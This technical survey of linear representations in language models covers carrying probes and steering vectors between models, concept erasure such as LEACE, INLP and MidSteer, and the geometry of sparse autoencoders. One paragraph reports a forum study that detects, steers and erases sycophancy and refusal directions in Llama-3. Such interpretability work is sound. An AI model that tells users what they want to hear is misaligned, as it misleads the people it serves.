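A steering vector and a probe vector need different rules when researchers move them between models, for the same reason that they respond differently to a change of coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M_AB, plus a constant, that predicts model B's activation from model A's on the same neutral text, and a separate map M_BA for the reverse. A displacement goes forward through the first map, and a readout goes through the transpose of the second:

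δ_B = M_AB δ_A and w_B = M_BA^T w_A

The second rule keeps the probe's score approximately the same, up to a constant. If the map had an exact inverse, these rules would be the transformation rules from the section on angles.

If channel 2 of the two-channel example is ten times larger in model B, the probe (1, 2) should become (1, 0.2), as before. Transforming it as a displacement instead multiplies its second component by ten. The result is (1, 20), which points almost entirely along channel 2, and d' falls from 4.63 to 0.04.

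The researchers tested both rules on probes and mean differences for the six ordered pairs of models and two concepts. For probes, the table gives the carried probe's above-chance AUROC as a share of that of the target model's own probe. For mean differences, it gives the carried vector's steering effect as a share of the effect of the target's own Δμ.

| Vector | Correct rule | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
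| Probe carried into Gemma | 86–91% | −10 to 17% |
| Probe carried into LLaMA or Qwen | 81–91% | 62–87% |
| Mean difference carried from Gemma | 62–81% | −13 to 7% |
| Mean difference carried from LLaMA or Qwen | 44–93% | 21–85% |

The distinction between readouts and displacements therefore matters in practice, most of all when Gemma is involved. A map restricted to rotations transforms both kinds of vector the same way. With such a map, probes kept about as much of their AUROC as with the correct rule in 10 of the 12 cases, but lost more in the two cases where sentiment probes were mapped into Gemma.

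Probes also seemed to transfer better than steering vectors. The carried probe kept a larger share of its performance than the carried mean difference in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this advantage comes from measuring probes by AUROC, which can stay near 1 even after a probe has lost much of its separation. Measured by d', the carried probes kept 65 to 79% of their separation and did better than the mean difference in 9 of 12 cases. The maps predicted activations much less well on the concept texts than on neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set beforehand, and the cases overlap because they all involve the same three models.

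The cosine between two steering vectors can also be a poor predictor of how similarly they steer a model. When the researchers carried the mean-difference sentiment vectors of LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma, the carried vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as Gemma's own vector did. At intermediate values of λ, the carried directions had positive cosines with Gemma's own, up to 0.50 for LLaMA and 0.64 for Qwen. The cosines became negative only at the Δμ end, where most of the length of Gemma's vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

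## Which direction must be removed to erase a concept?

A projection erases a concept only if it removes the mean difference Δμ. Removing the probe vector w makes that probe useless, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can usually still detect the concept.

In the two-channel example, w points along (1, 2) and Δμ is (3, 0). Projecting out w leaves only the part of each activation that lies along (2, −1). A readout with those weights has class averages 6 apart and a within-class standard deviation of 2.33, so d' is still about 2.6 and the AUROC about 0.97. Projecting out Δμ leaves only channel 2, where the classes have the same average and d' is zero.

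### When is a concept linearly erased?

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. A constant guess gives the same answer, such as the share of positive examples, for every activation. "Better" means a lower average loss, for any convex loss, including the log loss of logistic regression.

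If the class means are equal and the loss is convex, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Replacing each example's score with the average score of its class never raises the average loss, because the loss is convex. The class averages are w^T μ₊ + c and w^T μ₋ + c, which are equal when the means are, so the replacement is a constant guess.

Conversely, if Δμ isn't zero, some linear classifier beats the best constant guess. That guess is logistic regression with w = 0. There, the gradient of the log loss with respect to w is −π(1 − π)Δμ, where π is the share of positive examples, so a small step along Δμ lowers the loss.

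An edit of the form h → Ph + b changes the mean difference Δμ to PΔμ, so it linearly erases the concept only if PΔμ = 0. Projecting out the probe vector w achieves this only when w and Δμ are parallel.

The theorem concerns average loss, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose the positive examples score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the negative examples score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both classes average zero, but a cutoff at zero classifies 75% of the examples correctly. Equal means guarantee that two classes are indistinguishable only if both are Gaussian with the same covariance.

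### Why removing probes takes many rounds

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects out its weight direction, and repeats on what remains until no classifier beats guessing the most common class. In the two-channel example, the second classifier would use (2, −1), and removing that direction as well would erase both channels.

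The number of rounds depends on the angle between the probe and Δμ. Projecting out w leaves a mean difference of length

‖Δμ‖ √(1 − cos²(w, Δμ))

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, directions near the best probes had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, so removing one of them would leave 89 to 97% of the length of Δμ. The separation d' can fall by a larger percentage than the length. In the two-channel example, the length falls by 11% and d' by 44%.

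Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, give another reason why INLP needs many rounds. INLP typically uses support vector machines, whose weights depend on the examples near the boundary. Most examples lie further inside their class and have little or no influence on the weights, but they still determine the class means. Projecting out Δμ instead removed linearly readable gender from word embeddings in one step, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds.

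INLP scored better on some other measures. For example, similarities between word vectors had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings after INLP, compared with 0.37 after the single projection. But projecting out random directions after Δμ produced the same improvement, so the gain did not come from removing gender.

Belrose and colleagues found a larger difference between two erasure methods when they erased 18 part-of-speech classes in BERT, an older language model. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method removed 17 dimensions, the most that the differences between 18 class means can span.

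### The smallest edit that erases

Many edits satisfy PΔμ = 0, so one can ask which of them changes the activations least. Measure activations from their overall mean μ, and consider coordinate j of the edited activation. It is a readout p^T h, and it should stay as close as possible to the original h_j. With u_j for the readout that returns coordinate j, the problem is to

minimise (p − u_j)^T Σ_h (p − u_j) subject to p^T Δμ = 0

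where Σ_h is the total covariance. At the minimum, Σ_h(p − u_j) has to be a multiple of Δμ, so p = u_j − k_j w with w = Σ_h^-1 Δμ. The constraint then gives k_j = Δμ_j / (w^T Δμ). Doing this for every coordinate and restoring the mean gives

h' = h − Δμ · w^T(h − μ) / (w^T Δμ)

This is the two-class form of LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). The vector w has the same direction as Fisher's probe, so the formula measures the concept with the probe and removes it along the mean difference.

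In the two-channel example, w = (1, 2) and w^T Δμ = 3, so LEACE subtracts h_1 + 2h_2 from channel 1 and turns (h_1, h_2) into (−2h_2, h_2). The new value of channel 1, −2h_2, is the best linear estimate of its noise from channel 2. Projecting out Δμ would set channel 1 to zero and remove this estimate too, although it carries no information about the class.

| Edit | d' afterwards | Average squared change |
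|---|---|---|
| Project out w | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| Project out Δμ | 0 | 3.27 |
| LEACE | 0 | 2.67 |
| Shift each class by half of Δμ | 0 | 2.25 |

Ravfogel and colleagues had argued that an orthogonal projection does the least damage because it moves each point to the nearest point of the subspace it projects onto. That is true for a fixed subspace, but erasure fixes only the direction that must be removed, so LEACE can choose the subspace in which the edited activations lie.

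The LEACE edit is also the smallest under every inner product, because the derivation treats each coordinate separately and works in any set of axes. The edit therefore doesn't depend on the choice of units, whereas projecting out Δμ with the ordinary dot product gives different edits in different units.

LEACE can lengthen an activation. In the example, it turns (0, 1) into (−2, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and the orthogonal projection, which still erases the concept because both matrices send Δμ to zero.

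The edit in the last row of the table requires knowing each example's label. When the classes are equally large, the smallest possible edit adds ½Δμ to negative examples and subtracts it from positive ones, according to a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE. But this edit can make the concept easier to detect with a nonlinear classifier. Suppose a coordinate is always a whole number and its class averages differ by 0.5. After the edit, every negative example's value ends in .25 and every positive example's value ends in .75. LEACE doesn't use the label of the example it edits, so it can't add information about that label.

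### Why the mean difference is the safe direction to edit

Belrose also argues for adding Δμ when steering, in a post on the EleutherAI blog. Suppose the model uses a linear readout β for its own version of the concept, which may differ from the researcher's labels. The only assumption about β is that, with a suitable constant, it predicts the labels better than a constant guess.

So β^T Δμ > 0. Otherwise the positive class's average score would be no higher than the negative class's, and by the averaging argument above, a constant guess would do at least as well. Conversely, any β with β^T Δμ > 0 can beat the constant guess if scaled suitably. The only restriction the labels place on the model's readout is therefore that it lies in this half of the space.

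Adding a vector v changes the readout by β^T v. If v is a positive multiple of Δμ, this change is positive for every β that has a positive product with Δμ. If v points in any other direction, the change is negative for some such β. In the two-channel example, adding (1, 2) lowers the readout by 3 when β = (1, −2), which has a positive product with Δμ. If β is known, adding a vector in the direction of β raises the readout the most for a given Euclidean length.

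This result is stronger than Im and Li's steering theorem, which leaves out how the model reads the activation. But it guarantees only the sign of the effect, which could be tiny, and it gives equal weight to readouts that no trained model would use. It also doesn't count side effects.

### From erasing to switching

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that the common practice of projecting out Δμ is the same edit as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. A weaker condition on the covariance is enough, because the two-class formula makes w parallel to Δμ whenever Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ_h.

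Preserving the mean also matters, because it keeps activations nearer to the values that later layers normally receive. If the two classes are equally large and average 20 and 23 along Δμ, an ordinary projection moves every activation to 0 along that direction, whereas LEACE gives both classes an average of 21.5.

Subtracting twice as much as LEACE does swaps the two class means. This is awkward when the aim is to change one concept into another, because turning horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer makes the change in one direction only. Let c_1 and c_2 be the covariances of the activation with the labels "horse" and "motorcycle". For a single pair of concepts, its formula becomes

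h' = h + (c_2 − c_1) · w_1^T(h − μ) / (w_1^T c_1), with w_1 = Σ_h^-1 c_1

The edit uses the probe for "horse" to measure how much "horse" is present, then adds the difference between the two concepts' directions, scaled by that amount. Setting c_2 to zero gives LEACE.

In the image generator SDXL, the plain swap, the LEACE swap and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer but fell to about 53 with the other two.

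Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest strength they tested, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the LEACE swap lowered it to 0.346. The plain swap raised it to 0.380 and badly damaged unrelated text. MidSteer left helpfulness at its original level, so it reduced toxicity without measurably replacing it with helpfulness. This strength was five times the one the theorem prescribes, so the result doesn't directly test the claim that the change is minimal.

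### Does erasing a concept change what the model does?

A nonlinear part of the network may still detect a concept that no linear classifier can. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on word embeddings, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small ReLU network still reached 85%. Transformer layers contain similar nonlinear networks, so a later layer could make the concept linearly readable again.

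Two groups can also have equal means over a whole dataset but unequal means within parts of it. Suppose women's mean activation is 1 higher than men's among nurses and 1 lower among surgeons, with equal numbers in each group. The overall difference is zero, but a classifier applied only to nurses can still detect gender. This may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The gap between the sexes in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after they retrained the classifier on the edited representations.

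Later layers can also recompute a concept from other tokens or from correlated features. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had changed. This raised the prediction loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. An orthogonal projection that removed the same differences between class means raised the loss to 3.24, worse than guessing tokens by frequency alone. Both edits erase the concept linearly, so the extra damage comes from other information that the orthogonal projection removes. A researcher who used only that projection would overestimate how much the model relies on part of speech.

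One small study, posted on a forum in 2026, tested detection, steering and erasure with the mean difference Δμ and the weights w of a logistic probe. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at layer 12 of a Llama-3 model, both directions detected the behaviour, and steering along either one changed how often it occurred. Projecting out Δμ reduced the behaviour, but projecting out w had no clear effect. This fits the theorem, since removing w usually leaves most of Δμ in place. Results on refusal varied between models, and neither direction was reliably better to remove.

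The author attributes the failures of the mean difference to confounds, described in the section on sample size, and states that the mean difference is optimal when the two classes have identical covariances. The two-channel example shows that identical covariances are not enough. For the mean difference to be the best classifier for every concept, the activations must also spread equally in all directions.

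The sycophancy result comes from one layer of one model, and the study covers only two behaviours. It used ordinary projections rather than LEACE, so it can't separate the effect of removing the concept from the effect of removing whatever correlates with it. If behaviour doesn't change after an edit, the model may not have used the direction, or, as the author acknowledges, later layers may have restored what the projection removed.

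## Why do a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors differ?

Take two decoder vectors of length 1 that are 60° apart, d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.5, 0.87), and an activation h = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2. Reading latent 1 with its own decoder vector gives

d_1^T h = f_1 + 0.5 f_2

because the two vectors have a dot product of 0.5. If only latent 2 is active, with value 4, this readout returns 2 for a latent that is absent. A readout ignores latent 2 only if it is orthogonal to d_2. The one that also returns f_1 at the right size is e_1 = (1, −0.58), which lies 30° from d_1, so the cosine between them is 0.87.

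The decoder vector can't tilt the same way, because it has to add back latent 1's contribution to the activation. That contribution is a multiple of d_1, so adding a multiple of e_1 instead would leave an error along the second coordinate.

### The best linear encoder

Suppose that the latents are uncorrelated, that latent i has variance v_i, and that all quantities are measured from their means. The readout e with the smallest average squared error (f_i − e^T h)² satisfies

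Σ_h e = Cov(h, f_i)

where the right-hand side lists the covariance of each coordinate of h with the latent. Since h is the sum of the terms f_j d_j, and f_i is uncorrelated with every other latent, this list is v_i d_i. Therefore

e_i = v_i Σ_h^-1 d_i

In the 60° example with both variances equal to 1, Σ_h = [[1.25, 0.43], [0.43, 0.75]], and the formula again gives (1, −0.58). The best classifier is related to the mean difference in the same way, by w = Σ_W^-1 Δμ. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the decoder vector is a pattern and the encoder vector is a filter.

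The formula fails when latents are correlated. If f_1 and f_2 have a correlation of 0.5, it gives (1.33, −1.54), which responds to latent 2 with a weight of −0.67. The covariance between the activation and f_1 is then d_1 + 0.5d_2, not d_1, and using it in the formula restores (1, −0.58).

The latents of a trained SAE are often correlated. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on text embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text) of scientific abstracts. They found families in which one general latent is active alongside each of several more specific latents, which are rarely active with one another. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a clearly interpretable family, depending on the SAE.

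### More latents than dimensions

If we add a third decoder vector, d_3 = (−0.5, 0.87), to the same plane, only the zero readout is orthogonal to both d_2 and d_3. Every nonzero readout of latent 1 therefore has some interference, and the best one depends on how much each latent varies.

If all three latents have variance 1, Σ_h is 1.5 times the identity and e_1 points along d_1. If latent 2 instead has variance 4, e_1 points along (1, −0.35), which is 19° from d_1. The readout then includes 0.2 of latent 2 rather than 0.5, but −0.8 of latent 3 rather than −0.5. As the variance of latent 2 grows, the angle approaches the original 30°.

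Overlap between decoder vectors is not enough to make e_i and d_i point in different directions. Under the formula, they point the same way whenever d_i is an eigenvector of Σ_h, which is true for every latent when the activations are whitened.

The ReLU can also remove interference. If the encoder reads latent 1 along d_1, a constant of c_1 = −2 reduces the false reading of 2 to zero, but it also lowers a true value of 4 to 2 when latent 1 is active alone. The best tilt for the encoder therefore depends on how often the latents are active together.

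The ReLU also changes which covariance matters. The gradient with respect to e_i is zero on every input where latent i is inactive, so only the other inputs shape e_i directly. On those inputs, define

t_i = d_i^T (h − b − Σ_{j≠i} f_j d_j)

This is the value that latent i would need in order to complete the reconstruction along d_i. Setting the gradients of the SAE loss for e_i and c_i to zero shows that the encoder is the least-squares prediction of t_i from h, lowered by λ/2 because of the sparsity penalty. So

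e_i = Σ_i^-1 Cov_i(h, t_i)

where the subscript i means that the covariances are taken over the inputs on which latent i is active. If the other latents account for their own share of these activations and are uncorrelated with latent i there, this reduces to e_i ∝ Σ_i^-1 d_i. Each latent has its own Σ_i, so a single matrix need not convert all the decoder vectors into encoder vectors.

One could test the relation in a trained SAE by multiplying each encoder vector by Σ_h, or by its own Σ_i, and comparing the result with the decoder vector. The study of chain-of-thought probes confirmed the matching relation between probes and mean differences this way. The SAE measurements below give only the plain angle between e_i and d_i. They show that the vectors differ, but they barely test the formula, because it is compatible with almost any acute angle.

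### Tied and untied weights

Some of the first SAEs for language models, in 2023, had tied weights, so the encoder vector e_i equaled the decoder vector d_i and training adjusted one vector per latent. Bricken and colleagues trained the two vectors separately in theirs.

Tying the encoder and decoder vectors nearly halves the number of parameters and makes each latent respond to the same direction it adds. But a tied encoder can remove interference only with the constant c_i, which also lowers the latent's true values. An untied encoder can instead reduce interference by tilting its vector away from the interfering directions.

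O'Neill and colleagues argue for untied weights on these grounds. They start each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector and let training adjust the two separately. The cosine similarity between them therefore starts at 1, and its final value shows how far training has moved them apart.

### Measured angles

O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE with 9,216 latents on embeddings of machine learning abstracts. The mean cosine between a latent's encoder vector e_i and its decoder vector d_i was 0.57, an angle of about 55°. The cosine tended to be slightly lower for latents whose decoder vector had a close neighbour. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to interference, because an isolated latent's encoder vector can stay close to its decoder vector, but a close neighbour forces it to tilt away.

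The weak correlation doesn't count against this explanation, because the nearest neighbour causes only a small part of the interference. These embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so there are six latents per dimension. The squared cosines between a decoder vector and all the others must therefore add up to at least 5 on average, however the vectors are arranged. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.7 contributes only 0.49 to this sum.

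In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the cosine between encoder and decoder vectors in two published sets of SAEs for language models. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean was about 0.8 in most layers but fell to about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was substantially lower than in Gemma at every depth.

The Llama SAEs have eight latents per dimension and the Gemma SAEs have between four and five, so crowding may explain part of the difference between the models. It can't explain the drop in Gemma's early layers if the SAEs there have the same number of latents. The cosines also depend on the units. O'Neill and colleagues standardised their embeddings before training, so their 0.57 is a cosine in standardised coordinates and isn't directly comparable with the Gemma figures.

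### What the encoder reads and what the decoder writes

Liu and Deng define a latent as the pair of its encoder vector e_i and decoder vector d_i, and interpret both using the model's weights, without running the model on any text. To see what a latent reads, they take the dot product of e_i with every token's embedding. A high score means the embedding pushes the latent towards being active. To see what it writes, they apply the model's final normalisation to d_i and take the dot product with every unembedding vector. A high score means the latent makes the corresponding token more likely to come next.

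The researchers count a latent as semantic on one of these lists if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens dominate the scores. For example, the top tokens of one Gemma latent are "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words. The cutoffs are the medians at one chosen layer, so the percentages are somewhat arbitrary, but the pattern across layers changed little when the researchers moved the cutoffs moderately.

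In Llama, almost no early latents have a coherent decoder list, but more than half of those in the last layer do. Coherent encoder lists are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. A researcher who looked only at decoder vectors would conclude that early latents have little to do with particular tokens, although many of them respond to one.

In Gemma, both lists are coherent most often in the first and last layers and least often in the middle, partly because Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding vectors. If e_i and d_i were parallel in such a model, the two lists would be nearly identical.

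The decoder vector also affects the next layer's attention, since its heads compute their queries and keys from what the latent adds. Liu and Deng simulated this effect from the weights. In their simulation, an average across layers of 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama directed over 95% of their attention to ten other latents in at least one head.

The researchers tested the decoder lists by setting single latents to zero. This changed the score of the latent's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length changed that score by a median of at most 0.13. The comparison favors the listed latents, because the researchers matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the latents' values, and they used texts on which the listed latent was strongest. Removing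 the listed latent therefore probably changed the activation more than removing the comparison latent did.

The evidence for the encoder lists is weaker. As Liu and Deng point out, setting a latent to zero removes what the latent writes, so doing this can't test what the latent reads. They rely instead on another language model, whose judgments of which lists were coherent agreed with theirs. This agreement doesn't show that the listed tokens activate the latent, which is especially uncertain in deeper layers, where earlier layers have already changed each token's activation.

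### When a latent misses its own concept

Training can also make the two vectors differ by dividing a concept badly among latents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes one such failure, feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific latent represents the general concept there instead.

A two-dimensional example shows why the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that every animal word adds (1, 0) to the activation and that dog words also add (0, 1). The natural dictionary has an animal latent with d = (1, 0) and a dog latent with d = (0, 1). On a dog word, both are active with value 1, so their values add up to 2. If the dog latent's decoder vector is instead (0.71, 0.71), that latent alone can reconstruct a dog word with a value of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, and the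 penalty is smaller.

For this to work, the animal latent has to stay off on dog words. Its encoder vector becomes (1, −1), which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Its decoder vector is still (1, 0), so the two are now 45° apart. Adding the decoder vector still moves an activation towards "animal", but the latent's value is a poor detector of animals because it misses every dog.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for latents whose decoder vector matches a concept but which never respond to it. Bal used a toy network that compresses 32 known input features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and paired each feature with the decoder vector that had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. A pair counted as a match if this value was at least 0.90.

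| SAE | Features matched, of 22 | Matched latents that never activate for their feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 active latents per input (well trained) | 22 | 2 |
| 13 active latents per input (degraded) | 18 | 3 |

The two silent matches in the well-trained SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for a degraded SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts the best match for each of the 22 features, although only about a tenth of the features in that SAE passed the 0.90 threshold.

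The two silent matches in the well-trained SAE arose because the toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and matching by the absolute value of the cosine assigned one latent to both features in such a pair. The latent's encoder responds only to the positive side, so the latent is active for one feature and never for the other. A signed cosine would be close to −1 for the silent matches and would have rejected both, so the problem lies in the matching rule as much as in the SAE.

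The decoder vector of a silent latent can still be useful for steering. When Bal forced such latents to a value with the correct sign, the missing feature's output rose between 143 and 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Setting the same latents to zero had no effect, because they were already zero. Bal also found a different failure in the degraded SAE, where a latent with a cosine of 0.92 stayed inactive because other latents filled the 13 active places. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, seven of 83 concepts had a matching decoder vector, and one of the seven latents never activated for its concept. This sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

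### Scoring by direction instead of dot product

An ordinary encoder takes the dot product of e_i and the activation, so doubling the activation's length doubles the score. But the layers that read the residual stream first normalise it, which discards most of the information about length. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, swapping the directions of two random tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as swapping their lengths.

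Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, therefore changed the encoder's score to

β ‖h − b‖^a cos(h − b, e_i) + c_i

where training sets the scale β and the exponent a. With a = 1, this is the ordinary score up to a scale. With a = 0, only the direction of the activation counts. Training started at a = 0 and settled at about 0.26. An activation ten times as long as another with the same direction then gets a score about 1.8 times as high before the constant, instead of ten times. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

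The decoder and the reconstruction loss stayed the same, and both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance in the activations. But the best single latent for a labelled concept classified it with an average accuracy of 0.81, up from 0.67. The ordinary encoder did better on only one of the eight tasks, sentiment, by 3.5 points.

Most of the gain came from latents that had no counterpart in the ordinary SAE. The encoder's scores determine which latents are active, and inactive latents receive almost no training signal, so a scoring rule that favours long activations also affects which decoder vectors the SAE learns. Many of the ordinary SAE's unmatched latents were active mainly on the longest activations. Reweighting the loss to equalise the training signal across activations of different lengths closed little of the gap, so Naihin and Stambler attribute the effect to the scoring rule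 itself.

This encoder is no longer a linear function of h, so e_i = v_i Σ_h^-1 d_i doesn't apply directly. At a = 0, the score is a linear function of the activation scaled to length 1, and the relevant covariance would be that of the scaled activations.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn different decoder vectors. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Delisle and Tan trace part of this difference to the first principal component of the residual stream. A few tokens have extremely large values in a few coordinates, so this component accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they studied.

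A TopK SAE can rebuild that component in many ways. To produce (6, 0), it can use one latent with decoder vector (1, 0) and value 6. It can also use two latents, each with value 5, with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), whose second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and TopK training doesn't penalize the size of the values.

In the second solution, both latents must be active in proportion to the first coordinate, so both can have an encoder vector along (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with each decoder vector. The two latents are always active together, which breaks the assumption behind e_i = v_i Σ_h^-1 d_i. That formula would turn the encoder vectors away from the direction with the most variance, but these latents have to read along it.

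Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked in a second SAE for a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to each latent's. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. Latents that share the first component are only about 1% of the dictionary, but they rank high because removing one leaves the others' sideways parts uncancelled. In four tested models, removing only the latent's sideways part reproduced 88 to 100% of the increase in loss.

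A penalty on the sum of the latents' values favours the first solution, since 6 is less than 5 + 5. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. Removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, where the component accounts for 78% and 70% of the variance, the share was already 87% and 92%.

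These corrections make the most important latents reproducible, but not the whole dictionary. With the first component removed, only 44 to 68% of all latents had a match in another run. For the rest, the decoder vector still depends on the random starting point as well as on the model's activations.

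## Do dictionary vectors match the probe and the mean difference?

Labelled examples of a concept are enough to compute a probe vector w and a mean difference Δμ. To get a decoder vector d_i for the concept, someone must choose which of an SAE's thousands of latents represents it. In the largest benchmark discussed below, changing how the latent was chosen raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.92 with the same dictionaries.

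### Ways to choose a latent

The easiest way to find a dictionary latent for a concept is to search automatic descriptions of the latents. A language model reads the texts that activate a latent most and writes a short description, and the website Neuronpedia publishes these descriptions for whole dictionaries. The search needs no labelled examples, but a description based on the strongest activations may not cover what the latent does on ordinary text.

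With labelled examples, one can instead compare each latent's values on the two classes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) ranks latents by the absolute difference between their class averages, keeps the top k, and trains a linear probe on their values. When all k latents are active, this is an ordinary probe whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the k latents' encoder vectors. The ranking favours latents with large values. For example, a latent that averages 10 on positive texts and 8 on negative ones ranks above one that averages 1 on positive texts and is never active on negative ones.

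A researcher who already has a supervised vector can also look for the latent closest to it. It makes sense to compare the mean difference with the decoder vector d_i, because both are displacements, and the probe w with the encoder vector e_i. The cosine between w and d_i can be below 1 even for a perfect match, as in the previous section's example of two decoder vectors 60° apart.

### Why one latent rarely equals one label

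Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They predicted that a post had a tag if the latent was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each latent by F1, corrected for how common the tag is. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts predicted to have the tag that do have it) and recall (the share of posts with the tag that were predicted to have it).

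Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are about baseball. A latent for pitchers is active on 30 of them and on nothing else, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 30% and its uncorrected F1 is 0.46. A latent for sport in general is active on all 100 and on 300 other posts, so its precision is 25%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.40. Selecting by F1 therefore gives the narrow latent. If each latent is simply on or off, their AUROCs are 0.65 and 0.83, so selecting by AUROC gives the broad one. Neither latent represents baseball specifically, but a paper could report either as its baseball latent, depending on its selection rule. Absorption, described in the previous section, adds exceptions that would not appear in any label.

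A concept can also be split over several latents. Suppose that n latents with orthogonal decoder vectors are each more active on positive texts by the same amount, and nothing else differs. The mean difference is then a multiple of the sum of their decoder vectors, and its cosine with each one is 1/√n. That is 0.5 for four latents and 0.1 for a hundred. If the decoder vectors have a cosine of c with each other, the figure is

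√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

which is 0.79 for four latents with c = 0.5. A low cosine between Δμ and the best latent can therefore mean that the dictionary divides the concept more finely than the label does.

How finely a dictionary divides concepts depends partly on its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2. Many latents in the larger SAE had a near-copy in the smaller one, but 657 had no close match. In one example, the nearest decoder vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3. The dictionary also depends on its random starting point, as the previous section described. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the average cosine between matched latents from different starting points falls as the dictionary grows. A probe or a mean difference does not depend on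 the dictionary's size or starting point.

Some properties that a probe can read may have no latent of their own. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a physics model with 256-dimensional activations. A linear probe predicted the model's errors in reconstructing a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's validation tests for this property. The probe has an advantage over any single latent because it can combine all 256 dimensions and is trained on the labels.

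### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with supervised vectors on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, it used as concepts 500 Neuronpedia descriptions of latents from Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 responses to other instructions. The supervised methods trained on these 144 texts. The test texts also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

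In the steering test, the researchers added a multiple of each vector while Gemma answered ten instructions. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths for each concept and the other five to compute the reported score.

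For SAE latents, e_i was used to detect the concept and d_i to steer. Each of the other vectors was used for both. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edit of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuned change to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
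| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
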